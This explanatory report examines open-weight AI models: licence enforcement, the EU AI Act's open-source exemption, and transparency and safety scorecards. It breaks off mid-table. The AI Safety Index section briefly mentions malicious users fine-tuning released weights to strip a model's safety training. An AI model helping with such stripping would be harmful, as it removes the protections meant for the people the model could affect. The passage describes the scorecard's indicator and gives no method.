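Meta says it can't see what people type into a downloaded Llama model or what the model produces. It provides an email address for reporting violations, and the licence lets it terminate a violator's rights and require them to delete the model. Someone who runs Llama on a home computer to write fraudulent messages is unlikely to report the violation or delete the model if told to. Meta may also struggle to enforce the licence in court, since copyright may not cover model weights. It could argue that the user agreed to a contract, because using the model counts as acceptance under the licence, but it would first have to find the user.

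Commercial terms are much easier to enforce. A company that sells access to Kimi K3 has to advertise it, and Moonshot can look up the company's size and check whether the product displays the model's name. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison found seven providers offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, most of them at the same price as Moonshot. So the clauses that protect a developer's revenue will probably work better than those that protect the public.

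Hosting agreements might still be useful for safety. A cloud company can monitor requests to a model on its own servers and cut off customers who abuse it. Moonshot could require this in its agreements with large hosts. A rater can't tell from the public licence whether it does, so they would have to ask. The agreements would also have no effect on people who run K3 themselves.

Changes to the model affect everyone who downloads it, including people who ignore the licence. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before publishing K3.1 Pro's weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. The filtering probably made K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers than it would otherwise have been, but the model is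 probably still far more useful to them than its predecessor, which they could already download.

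## The EU AI Act: when the open-source label changes legal duties

The European Union's AI Act gives developers a legal reason to call a model open source. Since August 2025, companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to document them. The Act lifts some of these duties for models released under a free and open-source licence, but its criteria for the exemption differ from the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

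A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10^23 calculations to train, roughly the amount needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. The rules apply to any company that makes such a model available in the EU, wherever it is based. Uploading the weights to a public repository counts as making the model available.

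### Which duties the exemption lifts

The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the text of the main duties and the exemption. Article 54 adds the duty to appoint a representative, and Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

| Duty | Closed model | Exempt open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for authorities that request it | Yes | No | Yes |
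| Give documentation to companies that build the model into their products | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

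To qualify, a developer must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and usage.

The Act grants this relief because open models can contribute to research and economic growth, and because publishing the weights with the other information should already ensure "high levels of transparency". The second reason is weak, because weights don't reveal how a developer trained or tested a model. The Commission accepts part of this objection and still requires a copyright policy and a training summary, because an open licence may reveal little about the data or whether the developer respected copyright.

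The Act's exemptions for open-source models don't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model doesn't belong in the category.

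The Commission says an open licence is not enough to exempt these models, but doesn't explain at length why. The reason is probably that a regulator dealing with a potentially dangerous model needs to know what the developer tested and how it plans to limit harm, and can't learn this from the weights. Some of the extra duties are harder to fulfil after an open release. A developer can't monitor incidents on computers it has no access to, and protecting the weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them.

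*Article 53* covers models rather than the finished applications people build with them. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) explains that the Act separately exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk.

### Licence terms and payments that disqualify a release

The Act doesn't list acceptable licences. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how the Commission interprets the exemption. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

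A licence fails if it withholds any one of the four rights, a point that the law firm Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* also emphasises. The full text of the guidelines, which the marketing news site PPC Land (2025) hosts, gives four examples of disqualifying terms:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on distributing the model or its components
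- a restriction that depends on the number of users, such as an extra licence above a certain number
- a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for specific uses

A developer can still require credit, or require people who share modified versions to use the same terms.

The developer also can't make money from access to the model. A model doesn't qualify if the developer charges for commercial use, even if academics can use it for free, or offers it only on the developer's own website with advertisements. The developer may sell optional support or a premium version as long as people can use the model without buying either.

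The Commission treats requiring personal data like charging money, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security. A developer that requires contact details before people can download the weights, then uses those details for marketing, could therefore lose the exemption even if it charges nothing.

### Applying the test to two Meta models

Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence grants all four rights for free. The model should qualify if Meta also publishes the required information about its architecture and use, and if it is below the systemic-risk threshold. Developers often estimate training compute as six calculations per parameter for each token of training text. By that estimate, a 30-billion-parameter model like Glimmer would reach the threshold of 10^25 calculations after about 55 trillion tokens. That would be a very large dataset, so Glimmer is probably below the threshold.

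Llama 4 does not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions because of its license's 700-million-user clause. The Commission makes no exception for high thresholds, and its example of a disqualifying restriction closely matches Meta's clause.

Meta also denies developers based in the EU a licence for Llama 4's multimodal models. A developer can avoid being a model's provider under the Act by clearly excluding the EU market, but the exclusion has to cover products that contain the model. Meta lets companies based elsewhere sell such products in the EU, so it probably remains responsible for Llama 4 if one does.

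Kimi K2's licence is harder to judge. It requires commercial products to display the model's name, which is a form of credit the Commission allows, but the requirement applies only to very large products. Kimi K3's licence is a clearer failure because it requires large hosting companies to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

Bans on harmful uses are the most uncertain case. The guidelines first rule out any restriction on use beyond credit and sharing terms, but later accept "specific, safety-oriented terms" that are proportionate to a significant risk and don't unfairly target particular users. A ban on developing weapons might be allowed, while Meta's ban on helping to run a city's electricity grid is more doubtful. The Commission would have to decide whether each restriction is reasonable.

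### How a model can qualify but still fail the definition

The legal test is stricter than the Open Source AI Definition in a few respects, but it requires much less about data and code:

| Subject | Exemption under the AI Act | Open Source AI Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public, with a free and open-source licence | Public, on approved terms |
| Training code | Not required | Complete code, with an approved licence |
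| Training data | No condition, but the developer must separately publish a summary | Enough detail to build a substantially equivalent system |
| Bans on harmful uses | Possibly acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Models with systemic risk | Excluded | Can qualify |

Muse Glimmer can therefore qualify for legal relief while failing the definition, because Meta withheld the training code and data. The training summary doesn't replace them, since nobody could rebuild a model from it. It has to follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Publishing the summary is a separate duty, so a developer that didn't do it would break the law but, on the wording of *Article 53*, would still be exempt from the other documentation.

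If the Allen Institute trained a future OLMo with more than 10^25 calculations and released everything, the model would meet the Initiative's definition but would not qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions.

### Does the exemption reward open-washing?

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), an analysis of how companies might avoid the Act's requirements, identifies the open-source exemption as one route. The exemption reduces developers' paperwork on the implicit understanding that they give the public something valuable in return. A company could claim the exemption while withholding parts of the technology or its documentation, or while limiting access through sign-up forms and restrictive licences. According to the paper, this is possible partly because the Act does not define a free and open-source licence.

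The Commission's guidelines, published the following month, address much of this criticism. A company can't claim the open-source exemption for a model released under a licence like Llama's, and a sign-up form that collects data for commercial purposes can also disqualify a release. The systemic-risk limit prevents companies from using an open licence to avoid documenting their most powerful models.

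But the guidelines do little about missing components. Once Meta publishes Glimmer's weights under a permissive licence, along with the required information, it gets the same relief as a developer that also publishes all its data and code. The Act therefore gives Meta a reason to make its licence permissive, but not to release more than the weights and required information.

The exemption's benefit is also fairly small, since it saves a developer from writing two sets of documents and, in some cases, appointing a representative. A large company that also sells closed models must do this work for those models anyway, so it may care more about the reputation and wider use that an open release brings. The exemption probably matters more to a small developer that releases only open models.

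### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and order developers to reduce risks. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

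Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission has not published the full list.

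In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would work much better for a hosted model than for an open-weight one, whose downloaded copies would stay in circulation.

It is unclear how many exemption claims the AI Office can check. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

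The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, did not change this exemption. The Commission marks changed passages in its online copy of the Act, and *Article 53* has none. The amendments did delay the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

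No dispute over a claimed open-source exemption appears to have become public by early December 2026. Unsound claims could still go unnoticed, because Article 53 doesn't require developers to announce that they are relying on the exemption, and the Commission must keep the information it collects confidential. A dispute might start when a company that builds on a model asks the developer for documentation, is refused, and complains to the AI Office.

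Developers rarely discuss the Act in public. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched a million discussions, 73 million change records and more than 4.2 million project descriptions on Hugging Face. They found only about 1,500 items that referred to the Act. The descriptions mostly stated who was responsible for complying, with little about how. Some stated that the Act didn't apply because the model wasn't general-purpose.

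### What a missing document means for a rating

A rater who can't find a document on a developer's website shouldn't assume that the developer has broken the law. An exempt developer doesn't have to write the technical documentation, which includes test results. A closed developer must write it but only has to give it to authorities that ask, so it may not be public either. A missing training summary is better evidence of a breach because every developer must publish one.

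Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, so Meta isn't yet in breach for not publishing a training summary, even though it can't claim the open-source exemption. Muse Glimmer came out in August 2026, so it needed a summary immediately.

Many people who publish fine-tuned models have no duties as model providers. The Commission generally treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, they only have to document their own changes.

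A rater who relies on the "open source" label could excuse a developer whose licence disqualifies it from the exemption, or penalise an exempt developer for not providing a document the Act doesn't require from it. The rater should check the licence and, if possible, the training compute. Checking compute is particularly important for flagship models, which are the most likely to exceed the systemic-risk threshold and lose the exemption.

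An exemption shouldn't raise a developer's transparency score, because outsiders still have less information when a developer withholds documents legally. Suppose a rater looks for ten documents, three of which the developer is exempt from providing, and finds only six, all of them legally required. The developer should score 60% for transparency. If the rater also scores legal compliance, that score should exclude the three exempt documents, which gives six out of seven, or 86%. Of the four missing documents, only the required one could indicate a breach.

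## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: do open developers disclose more?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they tell the public about their flagship AI model and how they manage it. "Foundation model" means roughly the same as "general-purpose model" in the AI Act. Downloadable weights earn only one of the 100 points, so the scores can show whether companies that publish weights also disclose more about everything else. On average these companies do disclose more, but only because of two companies.

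Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched the index with other researchers in 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the third edition, came out in December 2025 and scored 13 companies. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024.

### The 100 indicators

Each indicator is a yes-or-no question worth one point:

| Domain | Indicators | Subjects | Average points |
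|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Training data, data workers, computing power, energy, code, cost | 9.2 |
| Model | 30 | Architecture, access, capabilities, risks, safeguards, release | 13.8 |
| Downstream | 36 | Usage, impact, monitoring, usage policies, accountability | 17.8 |

The index's indicators are fairly specific. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek a point for the size of its training data, because the company disclosed in its papers that it pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek gets no point for languages, because it said only that it had expanded coverage beyond English and Chinese, and the indicator requires the share of every language that makes up at least 1% of the text.

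Only nine indicators are the same as in 2024. Of the rest, 55 are new, and the researchers made the other 36 by changing, splitting or merging old ones. Some became stricter: a company could once earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it deliberately improved in post-training. Others became easier, such as those for which a company now has to disclose only its five largest sources of data instead of every source.

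A developer can earn many of the index's points by disclosing whether it does something, even if the answer is no. Under the published rules, it could earn at least 12 points by stating that it lacked things such as outside evaluators, post-training safeguards, risk thresholds, protection against theft of the weights, and a bug bounty. This is reasonable in a measure of disclosure, but a safety rater shouldn't treat those points as evidence of safety work.

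### How the researchers gathered evidence

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write a report answering all 100 questions. The researchers wrote reports on six others from public documents and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. They left out the other ten, including NVIDIA, whose Nemotron models score well on the Artificial Analysis Openness Index.

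Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct errors or disclose more, which raised scores by about ten points on average and by 19 for AI21 Labs.

The index covers only companies, so it excludes the non-profit and academic developers of OLMo, Apertus and BLOOMZ, three models near the top of the European index. Its "open" group therefore consists of companies that publish weights, and the results can't show how much the developers of the best-known fully open releases disclose.

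### What releasing a component earns

Publishing a component directly earns surprisingly few points:

| What the developer publishes | Points it can earn |
|---|---|
| Weights and their configuration file | Open weights; detailed architecture |
| Training and inference code | Code access |
| Training data | Outside access to the data; ability to replicate the data |
| Test code and prompts | Reproducible tests of capabilities, of risks and of safeguards |

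That makes eight points. A developer that published its data could also easily report the data's size, languages and subjects, but it would still have to state them.

A developer can earn the point for open weights while restricting who may have them, provided it is clear about the restrictions. Meta therefore keeps the point even though Llama 4 excludes developers based in the EU. Only IBM earned the code point; DeepSeek didn't because it published only inference code for R1. To earn the point for replicating the data, a developer must list all the training data that is public or available from third parties, a requirement that comes from the Open Source AI Definition.

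A closed developer can earn the point for outside access by naming one independent organisation that has direct access to its training data.

Many of the other questions are about facts that no downloadable file contains, such as how many requests the model receives each month, which countries people use it in, how often the company enforces its usage policy, and which governments have bought it. The company has to collect and publish this information.

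### Open and closed developers compared

| Company | Model scored | Weights | Who wrote the report | Customers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | Businesses | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | Businesses | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | Businesses | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Researchers | Both | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | Both | 41 |
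| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | Businesses | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | Both | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek R1 | Open | Researchers | Both | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Company | Consumers | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Researchers | Both | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | Researchers | Both | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Researchers | Consumers | 14 |
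| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Researchers | Both | 14 |

The five open-weight developers have 250 points between them, an average of 50.0. The eight closed developers have 279, an average of 34.9. Without IBM and AI21 Labs, the open average falls to 29.7, which is below the closed one. (Wan and colleagues give averages of 82.5 and 25.3 for the two open subgroups in one passage, but these don't match their final scores.)

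Removing the top scorers from only the open group is a little unfair. Removing Writer, the highest-scoring closed developer, as well lowers the closed average to 29.6, almost identical to that of the remaining open developers. The closed group has the higher median, at 37 to 32.

The totals also hide a difference in what the companies disclose. These are average points, calculated from the published scores for each subject:

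| Subject | Points available | All five open | DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba | Eight closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Properties of the training data | 5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Risks and safeguards | 10 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Monitoring after release | 7 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Usage and impact | 12 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba disclose much more than most closed developers about their models' size and architecture. Anyone with the weights and configuration file can work much of this out anyway. They get their single point for data properties by stating how much data they used. They disclose much less than the closed developers about risks and safeguards, which matter most to a safety rater. Alibaba scores zero out of ten on that subject, while Anthropic and OpenAI each score seven.

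### Other explanations for the gap

With so few companies, chance alone could produce a gap of this size. There are 1,287 ways to pick five companies from the 13, and 199 of them (about 15%) give an average of 50 or more. The 13 also aren't a random sample of AI developers, because the researchers chose prominent companies and some declined to take part.

The two groups also differ in their customers. Wan and colleagues class a company as business-focused if it sells access to its model through an API but has no consumer app on Google's app store. The four companies in this class average 68, and the other nine average 29. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more reason than an ordinary chatbot user to ask about training data and testing. Separating the companies by customer gives these averages:

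| Customers | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses only | 80.5 (IBM, AI21 Labs) | 55.5 (Writer, Amazon) |
| Consumers, or both | 29.7 (three companies) | 28.0 (six companies) |

Open-weight developers still lead in both rows, but the large gap is between two pairs of companies. Among the other nine, the gap is less than two points.

Companies that wrote their own reports average 54, compared with 25 for the rest. They could disclose things the researchers could not find, such as an organisation chart, but companies willing to write a report may also already be more transparent. Who wrote the report probably matters less for the comparison between open and closed developers, because three of the five open developers and four of the eight closed ones wrote their own. Authorship alone would give the open group a lead of about three points, but its actual lead is 15.

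The choice of flagship matters more. Mistral is known for its open-weight models, but it counts as closed because the researchers scored Mistral Medium 3, whose weights it kept private. Moving Mistral to the open group with the same score would cut the gap from 15 points to about seven. Mistral might have scored higher with an open model, though. It got 55 in 2024, when the researchers scored the open-weight Mistral 7B and Mistral wrote its own report.

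IBM may also have less to protect. It estimates that its Granite model cost $10 million in total, a small sum for a major developer. Google told the researchers that it withholds its computing figures because they could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose the least about computing power for the models that outsiders think used the most.

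This evidence suggests only that companies that publish weights tend to disclose more about a model's design and the amount of data behind it. It is impossible to tell from these 13 companies whether publishing weights makes a company more forthcoming about anything else. A company can also disclose a great deal without publishing weights, as Writer did in scoring 72 points.

### How Meta fell from first place

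Only six companies appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 |

Meta had the highest score of any company in 2023 and rose to 60 in 2024, but fell to 31 in 2025. The new indicators account for some of this drop, and comparing totals from different years is risky when only nine indicators stayed the same. But every company was scored on the new indicators in 2025, and IBM rose from 64 to 95.

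Meta disclosed less over time. It published a technical report for Llama 2 that listed categories of harmful content the model should avoid, but it published neither a technical report nor a similar list for Llama 4. It also stopped describing the stages of training and the instructions it gave people who created data. In 2024 it said how many chips it had used, but in 2025 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours.

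Meta released the weights of its flagship model throughout this period, so its fall is better evidence that open weights don't guarantee other disclosures than the group averages are.

### Is it fair to ask about downloaded copies?

Some of the questions are about things a developer can't see once people run a model on their own computers. EleutherAI raised this objection to the first edition in October 2023, in a critique by people who had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had. They counted more than ten questions that made no sense for a research model under a permissive licence. Hugging Face, for instance, couldn't know how many people BLOOMZ affected, and secretly monitoring its users would have been a breach of trust. Their own corrected score for BLOOMZ was 85%.

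The current rules partly address this objection. A developer that doesn't know its largest business users or the main outside products built on its model can earn the points for naming them by saying so. The published rules make no such exception for the point on amount of usage, which requires the number of monthly requests through each major channel. DeepSeek's download count on Hugging Face didn't earn it that point. A download count is a poor measure of use, since one copy could answer no requests or millions, but DeepSeek has no better figure for copies that other people run.

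DeepSeek also got no point for protecting its weights from theft because it hadn't described any measures, even though anyone can download R1's weights. It could have earned the point by saying it had no such measures. Companies lose points this way for leaving questions unanswered, and developers that didn't write their own reports lose the most.

Even so, these questions don't explain the low scores of the big open-weight developers. IBM earned 10 of the 12 points for usage and impact with a downloadable model, while xAI earned none with a model it hosts itself. DeepSeek runs its own app and API, so it could publish usage figures for those without monitoring anyone's private copy. Without the 12 questions, the average for DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba would rise from 30% to 33% of the available points, still below the average for closed developers, which would rise from 35% to 36%.

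A fairer version of the index would limit usage questions to services that the developer runs and leave out any question that doesn't apply. It could still score open-weight developers on whether they offer a bug bounty or a way to report misuse, because neither requires monitoring users.

EleutherAI also argued that companies could "pay to win" by hiring staff to write documents, while releasing the weights and training data earned only three points out of 100. The 2025 edition still has just three indicators that directly cover weights, access to data and the ability to replicate it. Companies that wrote their own reports scored higher, which is consistent with the complaint, but some of their answers are valuable. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build, which outsiders find very hard to estimate.

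### No new edition yet

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Stanford CRFM's page for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) still showed it in July 2026, and no 2026 edition seems to have come out by early December.

Wan and colleagues expect the training summaries required by the AI Act to increase disclosure about data in the next edition, and they matched the index's data questions to the summary template. Because both open and closed developers must publish these summaries, the summaries could raise both groups' scores and narrow the difference in what they disclose about data. IBM already has every upstream point, so any upstream gains would come from other companies.

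## The AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch: are open weights marked down?

A transparency score can treat open weights as one disclosure among many, but scoring safety is harder because publishing a dangerous model's weights may itself be unsafe. AI Lab Watch, a 2024 scorecard, at first favoured companies that kept their best models private. The newer AI Safety Index has one indicator that counts against open weights and another that partly counts in their favour, and its reviewers decide how much each one matters.

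### The dispute over AI Lab Watch

*AI Lab Watch* is a website that scores leading AI companies on what they do to prevent extreme risks. Zach Stein-Perlman launched it in 2024, alone and without funding. He listed actions that would make AI development safer, grouped them into categories such as deployment, risk assessment and security, and scored each company on them.

The first criterion in the deployment category was that companies keep their most powerful models private or release them through an API or something similar. A company that published weights could still meet this criterion by naming a specific risk-assessment result that would make it stop publishing them. The other deployment criteria offered no such alternative. They gave points for measures such as enforcing rules against misuse and checking customers' identities, which a company can do only for people who use its own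 servers, so an open-weight developer with an excellent policy on when to release would still have lost points.

One critic objected that this effectively penalized open release, and that the category's name didn't make the penalty clear. The critic added that Meta had held back many of its image and video models because of the danger of deepfakes, so it was evidently weighing costs and benefits. Another commenter, who had given feedback on the project before its launch, at first thought the objection was wrong but called the problem a bug after rereading the criteria.

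This commenter also argued that the measures weren't justified for the models of the time, which posed little risk. That objection applies to closed developers too, since a company that offers a weak model through an API gains little safety by checking every customer's passport, yet the criteria seemed to grade companies on whether they already did so.

Stein-Perlman agreed the criteria were flawed. He hadn't put much effort into the point because he didn't think fixing it would change any company's score. He also admitted that parts of the site described the criteria as requiring private weights, which contradicted the principle he had just accepted.

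### Credit for a credible plan

The proposed fix was to give companies credit for a credible plan to introduce protections once their models became powerful enough to need them. A company would earn credit for identity checks by checking customers now, or by showing that it was ready to start at a stated level of capability or risk, as long as that level wasn't too high.

An open-weight developer needs a slightly different plan, because it can't add identity checks to a model that people have already downloaded. It has to say in advance which capabilities would make it stop publishing weights. Here is how the repair would change the result for some hypothetical developers:

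| Developer | Credit under the original criteria | Credit after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts its model and checks customers | Yes | Yes |
| Publishes a weak model, with a credible threshold for stopping | No | Yes |
| Publishes a weak model, with no plan | No | No |
| Publishes a model that exceeds a reasonable threshold | No | No |

The drawback of this fix is that companies can earn credit for promises. Stein-Perlman saw this and didn't want to extend the fix to security, where he thought companies should have to demonstrate that their weights were safe from theft. The distinction makes sense because a company needs time and skill to build good security, but can stop publishing weights just by deciding to.

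It is less certain that a company will make that decision under commercial pressure. Reviewers for the 2026 AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. A rater who credits a company for a plan should therefore withdraw the credit when the company abandons the plan.

Meta has published something close to the plan that the repair calls for. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, describes three levels in Meta's Frontier AI Framework of July 2025:

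| Risk level | What the model can do | What Meta says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gives no significant help towards a catastrophic scenario | Release |
| High | Gives significant help, but can't uniquely enable a scenario | Not release |
| Critical | Can uniquely enable at least one complete scenario | Stop development |

Under the repaired criteria, Meta could have earned credit for this while still releasing Llama. But a rater would have struggled to judge whether the thresholds were low enough, because Meta cited security as a reason to withhold details of how each scenario might unfold. Meta's newer framework, published in April 2026, requires the company to outline how it plans to deploy each frontier model, and open release is one of the options. Reviewers praised the framework's threat modelling but criticised it for not disclosing thresholds and for giving the board no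 power over deployment decisions.

Stein-Perlman announced a new scorecard in May 2025. According to an unofficial copy of the site, he later asked companies to prepare against catastrophic misuse through their APIs "once models are capable of enabling catastrophic harm". This includes the capability condition the commenter had wanted but still covers only API deployments. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

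### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June from public sources and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the domains in their fields. The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain scores into an overall score, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

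| Company | Flagship model | Flagship weights | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Information Sharing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Private | B- | B- | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Private | C | C+ | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Private | C | C | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Private | D- | C- | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | Open | C- | D- | D | 0.88 |
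| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | Private | C- | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | Grok 4.2 | Private | F | D | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 | Open | D- | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | Open | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

The other three domains are Risk Assessment, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability. The three companies with open flagship models each got an F in all three.

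The open group averages 0.56 overall and the closed group 1.63. This gap is a poor measure of any penalty for openness, because the closed group includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which publish far more about their risk testing than the rest. Without them, the closed average falls to 0.95.

### One indicator against open weights, and half of one in favour

The only two indicators that deal directly with weight release are among the nine in the Current Harms domain. One, "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", assesses whether a company stops people from removing a model's safety training. The Future of Life Institute includes it because malicious users can strip the protections from released weights. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can keep its filters running throughout.

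The evidence for this indicator describes the weights of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as protected. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have released their frontier weights with "no tamper-resistant safeguards". In theory, a company could release weights and still score well if its safeguards survived modification, but Casper and colleagues doubt that any will. For now, keeping the weights private is the only reliable way to score well on this indicator.

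Open weights can help a company under "User Privacy", however. This covers whether a company trains its models on users' conversations by default and whether people can run a powerful model privately. The institute counts downloadable weights as evidence that they can. A hospital that runs GLM-5 on its own computers, for example, doesn't have to send patients' records to Z.ai.

The two indicators probably don't cancel out. Weight release is the main subject of the fine-tuning indicator but only half of the privacy indicator, and DeepSeek and Z.ai score lower on the other half because they train on user inputs by default. A reviewer who counted all nine indicators equally would probably mark an open-weight developer down slightly.

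Open weights can also affect the indicator on safety incidents, in both directions. The evidence for OpenAI includes its ability to roll back a model worldwide, as it did with GPT-4o. Mistral can't roll back downloaded copies of its models. Rollback is valuable, but an open-weight developer can't fully adopt it, which is the same problem the critics found in AI Lab Watch.

On the other hand, misuse of downloaded models is hard to trace. The incidents listed for OpenAI and xAI mostly involve chatbots that the companies run themselves. Those listed for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral involve leaked data, cyberattacks and excessive data collection, but not misuse of downloaded weights. Such misuse may be rare, or it may happen where neither developers nor journalists can see it. If it is going unseen, the incident record makes open-weight developers look better than they should.

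### No credit for publishing data, code or weights

The Information Sharing domain has ten indicators, and none rewards a company for releasing a component. Two cover the instructions companies give their models and how they intend the models to behave. Five cover voluntary commitments, including answering the institute's survey and endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The other three cover incident reporting, openness about extreme risks, and engagement with regulation.

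DeepSeek would get no direct credit in this domain for publishing all its training data, but it would get credit for publishing its chatbot's system prompt, which is much less useful for an audit.

Training data would fit the Information Sharing domain, which the institute says also measures how openly companies share information about their products. The institute could reasonably defend leaving it out by saying that it wants to know how companies handle risk, and that the Foundation Model Transparency Index already covers training data. As the index stands, publishing weights can lower a company's score in Current Harms without raising its score in Information Sharing.

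Open weights could earn back a little credit in the Existential Safety domain. One of its four indicators covers support for outside safety research, which can include giving researchers access to models, and downloadable weights are an unusually complete form of access. Still, all three companies with open flagship models got an F in this domain, so either the reviewers gave them little credit for that access or their other failings outweighed it.

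### Does openness explain Mistral's last place?

Mistral, which came last, complained that the index penalises open-source efforts like its own, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. In its statement, Mistral accurately called its models "open weight" and said businesses can add whatever safety controls they need. It also warned about a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone, and argued for open models that outsiders can examine instead.

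Mistral is right that one indicator counts against it for releasing weights. The index also gives it no credit for controls that its customers add, although the institute could hardly check these. But most of Mistral's low grades have other causes.

Mistral hasn't published a safety framework, though open weights don't prevent a company from writing one. It cosigned the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to develop such frameworks. Mistral also didn't answer the institute's survey, where it could have told reviewers about any unpublished testing. It got an F for Risk Assessment, which is graded on evidence such as tests for dangerous capabilities and outside testing before release. An open-weight developer can do this kind of testing, as OpenAI showed when it tested modified versions of gpt-oss.

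Mistral's model also did badly on the four sets of safety benchmarks in Current Harms:

| Model | Flagship weights | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Private | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Private | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
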